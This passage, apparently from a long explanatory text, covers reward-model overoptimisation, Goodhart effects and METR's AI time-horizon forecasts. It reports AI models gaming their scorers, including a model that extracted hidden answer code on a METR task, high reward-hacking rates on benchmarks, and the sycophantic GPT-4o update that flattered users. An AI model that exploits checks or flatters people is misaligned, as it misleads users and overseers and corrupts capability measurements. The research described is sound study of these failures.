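The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 95% with a lead of three. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then optimise the language model against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-$n$ sampling is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. It generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

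Both methods cause a distribution shift. The reward model usually learns from answers that the language model wrote before optimisation, but optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, even if they were rare in that training data. Suppose 1% of the original answers have a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a strength, so that they outscore all the others. Only 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound answer, so a reward model that ranks every other pair correctly is 98% accurate on held-out comparisons. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers has the flaw 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 has it 99% of the time.

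The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this shift as a central concern of RLHF, because the language model always samples from its own current distribution. A held-out test of the reward model cannot measure the effect. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations distinguish a reward model's accuracy on fixed data from the performance of the language models trained with it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

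### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to label 100,000 comparisons in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised versions of GPT-3 against the proxies. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward and recorded it throughout.

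They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the distribution of answers before optimisation and $\pi$ the distribution afterwards,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

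$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model. The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, these points are $d=2$ and $d=4$.

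| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing among 22,000 answers instead of 147 takes 150 times as much computation and loses a quarter of the gain. The proxy score keeps rising, and in practice it is the only score developers can easily compute.

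For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, it reaches 1.36 at $d=2.7$ and returns to zero at $d=7.4$. Gao and colleagues point out that this formula cannot be right for very small distances, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a stricter test, predicting the results up to $n=60{,}000$ after they chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$.

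Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the shift away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model favours length, and the optimised model writes answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen this in other experiments. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, as with the signal and noise in a weather forecast. More optimisation then raises the expected true reward by less than it raises the proxy score, but does not lower it.

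One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which got a gold score of 0.55, slightly more than the sponge, so the gold model is also imperfect. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, which is the kind of gap that made the cost algorithm fail.

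Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

### Tests on newer models

Later work has found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. According to the overview *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 6.9 billion parameters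 overoptimised less under such methods than one with 1 billion. It also notes that Gao's evidence for a weak effect of policy size comes from only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one and test it on newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached, with $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

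This is because $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so returns diminish fast. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the gain of going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 compared with 0.992), so the exact shape is uncertain, but curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse.

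The theory also suggests how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow in step with $\log M$, and for best-of-$n$ it is close to $\log n-1$, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or with reinforcement learning, which they approximated by reweighting a fixed set of answers.

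*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ increases. If it rises and then falls, choosing among more answers will not make it rise again.

### When capability crosses a threshold

Gao's curves are smooth, but the true reward can also drop suddenly as a system becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They used nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and varied the size of the agents' neural networks. In some settings they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four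 of those five cases, the agents' behaviour changed in kind at a certain threshold and the true reward fell sharply.

In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks let a car merge from a slip road onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose nine highway cars drive at 30 metres per second if nobody merges, and all ten drive at 24 if the tenth car joins them. The average speed is 27 with the tenth car stopped and 24 with it moving, so stopping the car scores higher on the proxy even though its driver never arrives. A small network may never find this strategy, but a slightly larger one may, and the true reward then drops suddenly because there are few intermediate strategies between letting the car merge and stopping it.

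In most of the settings, true reward fell even though it had a strong positive correlation with the proxy reward, including in fully trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's. Each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

The count of five failures depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered patients' health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment. Many patients would prefer the larger network. In one version of the Atari game, more capable agents generally earned more of both the proxy reward and the true reward. Greater capability makes a flawed proxy more dangerous only if strategies that score better on the proxy do worse on the real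 goal.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

To limit overoptimisation, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a penalty can fail completely. They write $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ the error in its score. The result applies if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

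Suppose the chance that the proxy reward has an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A language model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is about $0.01\times\log(0.01/10^{-9})$, or roughly 0.15. If the model instead gives answers with errors above a million, which occur once in $10^{18}$ answers, 0.1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 1,000 or more and the divergence falls to 0.03. With larger errors given less often, the proxy reward can grow without limit as the divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all answers are the same as before, so the true value hardly changes.

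This is impossible when the errors are normally distributed. Raising the average error by 10 standard deviations then requires a KL divergence of at least 50, so the KL penalty discourages it.

The proof assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model and has a finite average, and that the true value is light-tailed. It shows only that such language models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more often increase the reward and the divergence together, which might still improve the true value. A bounded reward rules out the problem, but it can introduce new errors where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

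They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution. They also searched for sequences of text with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for so large a divergence. However, they could search only a tiny part of all possible texts.

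When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. In Gao's experiments, the true value declined instead. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value. In an example adapted from theirs, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors in their favor. The true value of the chosen answers therefore stays within about one standard deviation of the average, however strict the selection.

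### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company believed had gone wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

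A small change in the weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings get 20% of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the honest answer leads by $0.8-0.4=0.4$ points. If user ratings get 40%, the flattering answer leads by $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points.

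Optimisation then makes a slightly preferred behaviour much more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) starts from the exact solution to the penalised problem, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled. Suppose 10% of the original answers are flattering. If their reward is 0.2 points higher than that of the honest answers, their share rises to 45% with $\lambda=0.1$ and to 86% with $\lambda=0.05$. If their reward is 0.4 points lower, their share falls to 0.2% with $\lambda=0.1$.

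Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, looked fine, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update.

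The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Similarly, a held-out test on cost could not show that cost was the wrong label. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

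This is the company's own early assessment, and it contains no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. It also does not show whether the true reward first rose and then fell, as in Gao's curves. The account is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the new mixture of signals favoured flattery from the start.

### Models that exploit their scorers

Automatic scorers can also be imperfect rewards. A program that checks whether code passes a set of tests, for example, measures only what the tests cover. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring or set-up of a task. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and recognised that users did not want them, so a lack of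 understanding doesn't explain the behaviour. The behaviour also complicates capability measurements, because METR's estimated time horizons for models depend on whether such runs count as successes.

The measured frequency of reward hacking varies widely between models and benchmarks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 exploited the scorer in 84% of cases on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, and GPT-5.1-Codex in 70.5%. A model's rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on other tasks. Models that exploit the scorer less often can also do so more severely. GPT-5.1-Codex exploited the scorer least often on Kernel-Bench but had the largest average gaps between proxy and real scores.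 These gaps widened as models got more steps to work on a task, which resembles Gao's finding that more optimisation increases the gap.

Difficulty seems to matter too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the limit of what they could solve. From a separate test of Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the problems users had reported in earlier ones. Twenty tasks are a narrow basis for that conclusion, given how much cheating rates differ between benchmarks.

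### How much the remedies help

Improving the reward model helps, but slowly. In Gao's experiments, larger reward models lowered $\beta$, which moved the peak further out. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that using larger ones is not always practical, because reward models usually start from language models that are expensive to train. More comparisons also help, but with quickly diminishing returns if the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$.

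Stopping early keeps most of the possible gain in true reward. In the example above, choosing among 6 answers instead of 147 gives up a quarter of that gain, the same loss as choosing among 22,000. But finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not remove this need. It let the proxy score rise further at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score there, so its effect on true reward was like that of stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

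Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model, which brings its training data closer to the answers it has to judge. If a distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds with the same coefficients, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d\log k$. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, optimising against a single reward model loses the whole gain by $d=7.4$, but retraining once halfway would leave a gain of 2.6. The formula cannot hold for ever larger $k$. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust choice,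 although it left less room for optimisation.

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and marks down answers on which their scores differ, for instance by taking the lowest score. If three models give an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it counts as 0.1. This removes errors that only some of the models make, but if all three learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all make that mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation, including a study by Eisenstein and others, who conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

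When a program can check the answers to a task, as with arithmetic or coding problems, no learned reward model is needed, but the check can still be incomplete. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models with rewards from such checks, then tested them on harder programming problems from outside the training set. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 14% from one model and 10% from two others were cheats. The rates were lower than on an easier set of problems, which the paper attributes to the harder problems also being harder to cheat on.

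A countermeasure that reduces exploitation of a scorer on one set of tasks may not do so on another. SpecBench tested a countermeasure called retrospection in several settings. The most effective setting reduced the rate of exploitation on Kernel-Bench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench, a second set of tasks, from 44.1% to 64.8%.

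## METR's time horizon as a forecast of AI progress

Models that exploit their scorers also make it harder to forecast how fast AI will improve. Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI model can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do work that takes people weeks or months. This works only if the growth rate persists, METR's tasks resemble that work, and models that pass a task have actually done it.

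### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid people with relevant expertise to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says these people have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

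Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}} .$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each model. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, $\beta(\ln h-\ln t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, so the 80% horizon is $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of $h$ if $\beta=1$ and about a tenth if $\beta=0.6$.

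In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the possibility that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, which would give its success rate a half-life. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, which is much longer than METR's estimate. At 99% success, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

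A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on how long people take, not how long a model can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

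METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

### Which years to extrapolate from

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, calculated using the old estimates for the earliest models, but it was much shorter in recent years. The table extends each trend from the new estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, counts as a month of work.

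| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1.2 years |

The choice of window changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. It matters more than the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon, which has a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. After a year, that range becomes 10 to 44 hours on the slowest trend and 49 to 208 hours on the fastest, so the two forecasts do not overlap. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they decide how many years of records to retrain their models on.

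So far, the original trend has been more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it, which is the best argument for taking it seriously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to about 137 minutes by the time Opus 4.5 appeared nine months later. METR measured 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, although the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes the predicted 137.

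The result for the next model, Opus 4.6, is harder to interpret. When it was released, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the fastest trend predicted a horizon of 9.6 hours and the slowest predicted 7.0. METR measured 12 hours, which exceeded both predictions. But when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest trend. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

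Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. It finds that a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. The best models passed through most of that range between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 60 minutes on the new suite. The rise from there to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes took nine months, a doubling about every 113 days. A rate based on two models is rough, but it suggests that progress did speed up, though perhaps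 not to a doubling every 89 days.

There is also evidence that the pace has changed since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

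In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. A line fitted to past horizons cannot distinguish this explanation from AI speeding up AI research, but the two lead to different forecasts. If AI is speeding up the research, even the 89-day trend could be too slow, whereas growth that depends on ever-higher spending would slow down once budgets stop rising.

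### Few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR had measured human times for just 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By February 2026, METR (2026) had called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report, meaning that the best models could already complete most of its tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

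Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on large values of $\beta$. The penalty had made every curve too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models because their curves fell to 50% at longer task lengths. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

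Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve was steeper without those failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The recorded task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

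The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors than the horizons are. If every task is really half as long as recorded, every horizon halves, but the time between doublings stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, varied how the calculation treats human times, including failed human attempts. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

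An error in recorded task times changes the doubling time if the error grows with task length. Suppose measured horizons rose from 5 to 320 minutes, which is six doublings, but the tasks recorded as 320 minutes really take 160. Then horizons doubled only five times in the same period, and the doubling time is 20% longer. The recorded times for the hardest tasks could also be too short, if METR gave those tasks to its strongest people, and the trend would then understate progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

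Changing the tasks made more difference than changing the analysis. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. The two trends also used slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them, so it is unclear what wider population the 228 tasks represent.

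*The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's practice of leaving models with time horizons above 16 hours out of the trend. This keeps out unreliable figures, but it also removes the models that improved most, so the fitted trend could miss an acceleration.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it caught cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

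| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Even on the fastest trend, an increase of that size would take more than a year.

A model that cheats on a task fails a customer who wants working software, but it might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheats as failures can therefore underestimate the model's capability, and counting them as successes can exaggerate it.

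Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that those tasks are otherwise like the rest. But models may cheat most on tasks they find hard, as *Coding or Cheating?* found for several models. The remaining attempts would then make a model look too capable, just as a survey overstates vaccination rates when unvaccinated people do not respond. Here, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

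METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgement is partly based on the trend, it is not independent evidence for the trend.

### From METR's tasks to real work

Kwa and colleagues predicted that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month (167 working hours) within five years. All three trends in the table reach 167 hours well before that deadline in 2030, so the prediction depends less on the choice of window than on whether the results carry over.

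METR gives several reasons for caution. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours but might take an experienced colleague much less. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, so using such tasks may also favour AI.

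Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show how large the difference is. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, AI reached 80% success on real internal tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Projections from capability scores to METR's scale give 80% horizons that are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from differences in how task length is measured. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, which would reduce the two ratios to about 4 and 3. The comparison also uses projected horizons, which METR has not measured.

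The rate of growth matters more for forecasting. If real tasks were always ten times harder for AI than METR's, progress on them would be delayed but have the same doubling time. Naam reports that the gap is widening instead, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected. This is a serious objection to extending the trend to real work, but four months is a short period. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

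METR has since begun to test less clearly defined work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update it published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, so there is no trend on that task to extrapolate yet.

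## Checks before a model is put to use

METR's time horizons are informative about real work only to the extent that the test tasks resemble it. The same is true of any test developers run before putting a model to use. The test cases they choose determine which assumptions the test can check.

### Four ways to split the data

In a random split, developers set aside perhaps a fifth of their cases at random, train the model on the rest, and test it on the cases they set aside. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the test measures accuracy only on that distribution. A random split takes little effort and requires no dates or other details about the cases, but a model can score well on it even while the patterns are changing.

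Suppose a shop's daily sales rise by one item a day for 1,000 days, and a model predicts each day's sales by copying the nearest day in its training data. If the model trains on 800 days picked at random and is tested on the other 200, nearly every test day is next to a training day, and the average error is about one item. If it trains on the first 800 days and is tested on the last 200, it predicts day 800's sales for every test day, so its error grows from 1 item to 200 and averages about 100.

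*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) found a similar gap in second-by-second readings from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Every model did nearly as well on test data as on training data with a random split, but the models built from decision trees did much worse on test data with a split by time. Ten different random splits gave almost the same results, so repeating the random split would not have revealed the problem.

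Splitting by time tests stability, but many datasets don't allow it. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare prediction methods. The data might drift over time in 53 of them, but only 15 had timestamps. On eight industrial datasets, switching from random splits to splits by time changed which methods ranked highest. Even where a split by time is possible, it keeps the newest cases out of training and can only reveal changes that happened during the test period. Google Flu Trends did well on 42 weeks after its training period but missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic a year later.

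Splitting data by site or group tests coverage, because the model must make predictions for a hospital, country or type of patient that its training data did not include. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested models that look for tumours in tissue images. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at another hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95%. That hospital is only one example of how hospitals differ, however many images it supplies. Developers therefore need labelled data from several sites and have to train a new model for each site they leave out.

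Developers can test extrapolation by withholding the most extreme cases from training, as in the experiment that removed the strongest cyclones from a weather model's training data. They also need a control model trained with such cases for comparison, because even the best possible forecasts are too low on average for events chosen because their outcomes were high. This check takes at least two training runs, usually leaves few test cases, and cannot show how the model would perform beyond the most extreme event on record.

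### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Several models can fit the available data equally well and still make different predictions for new cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the number of people an infected person would infect per day at the start, and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only this difference.

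Suppose the rate is 0.1 per day. This fits a disease with $D=2$ and $\beta=0.6$, but also one with $D=20$ and $\beta=0.15$. With $R=\beta D$, the largest share of the population infected at the same time is

$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R},$$

which is 1.5% for the first disease ($R=1.2$) and 30% for the second ($R=3$). No held-out test on the early weeks can tell which forecast is right.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. To test for this, they trained the same neural network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests on the trained models, which are sets of cases designed to reveal a particular weakness.

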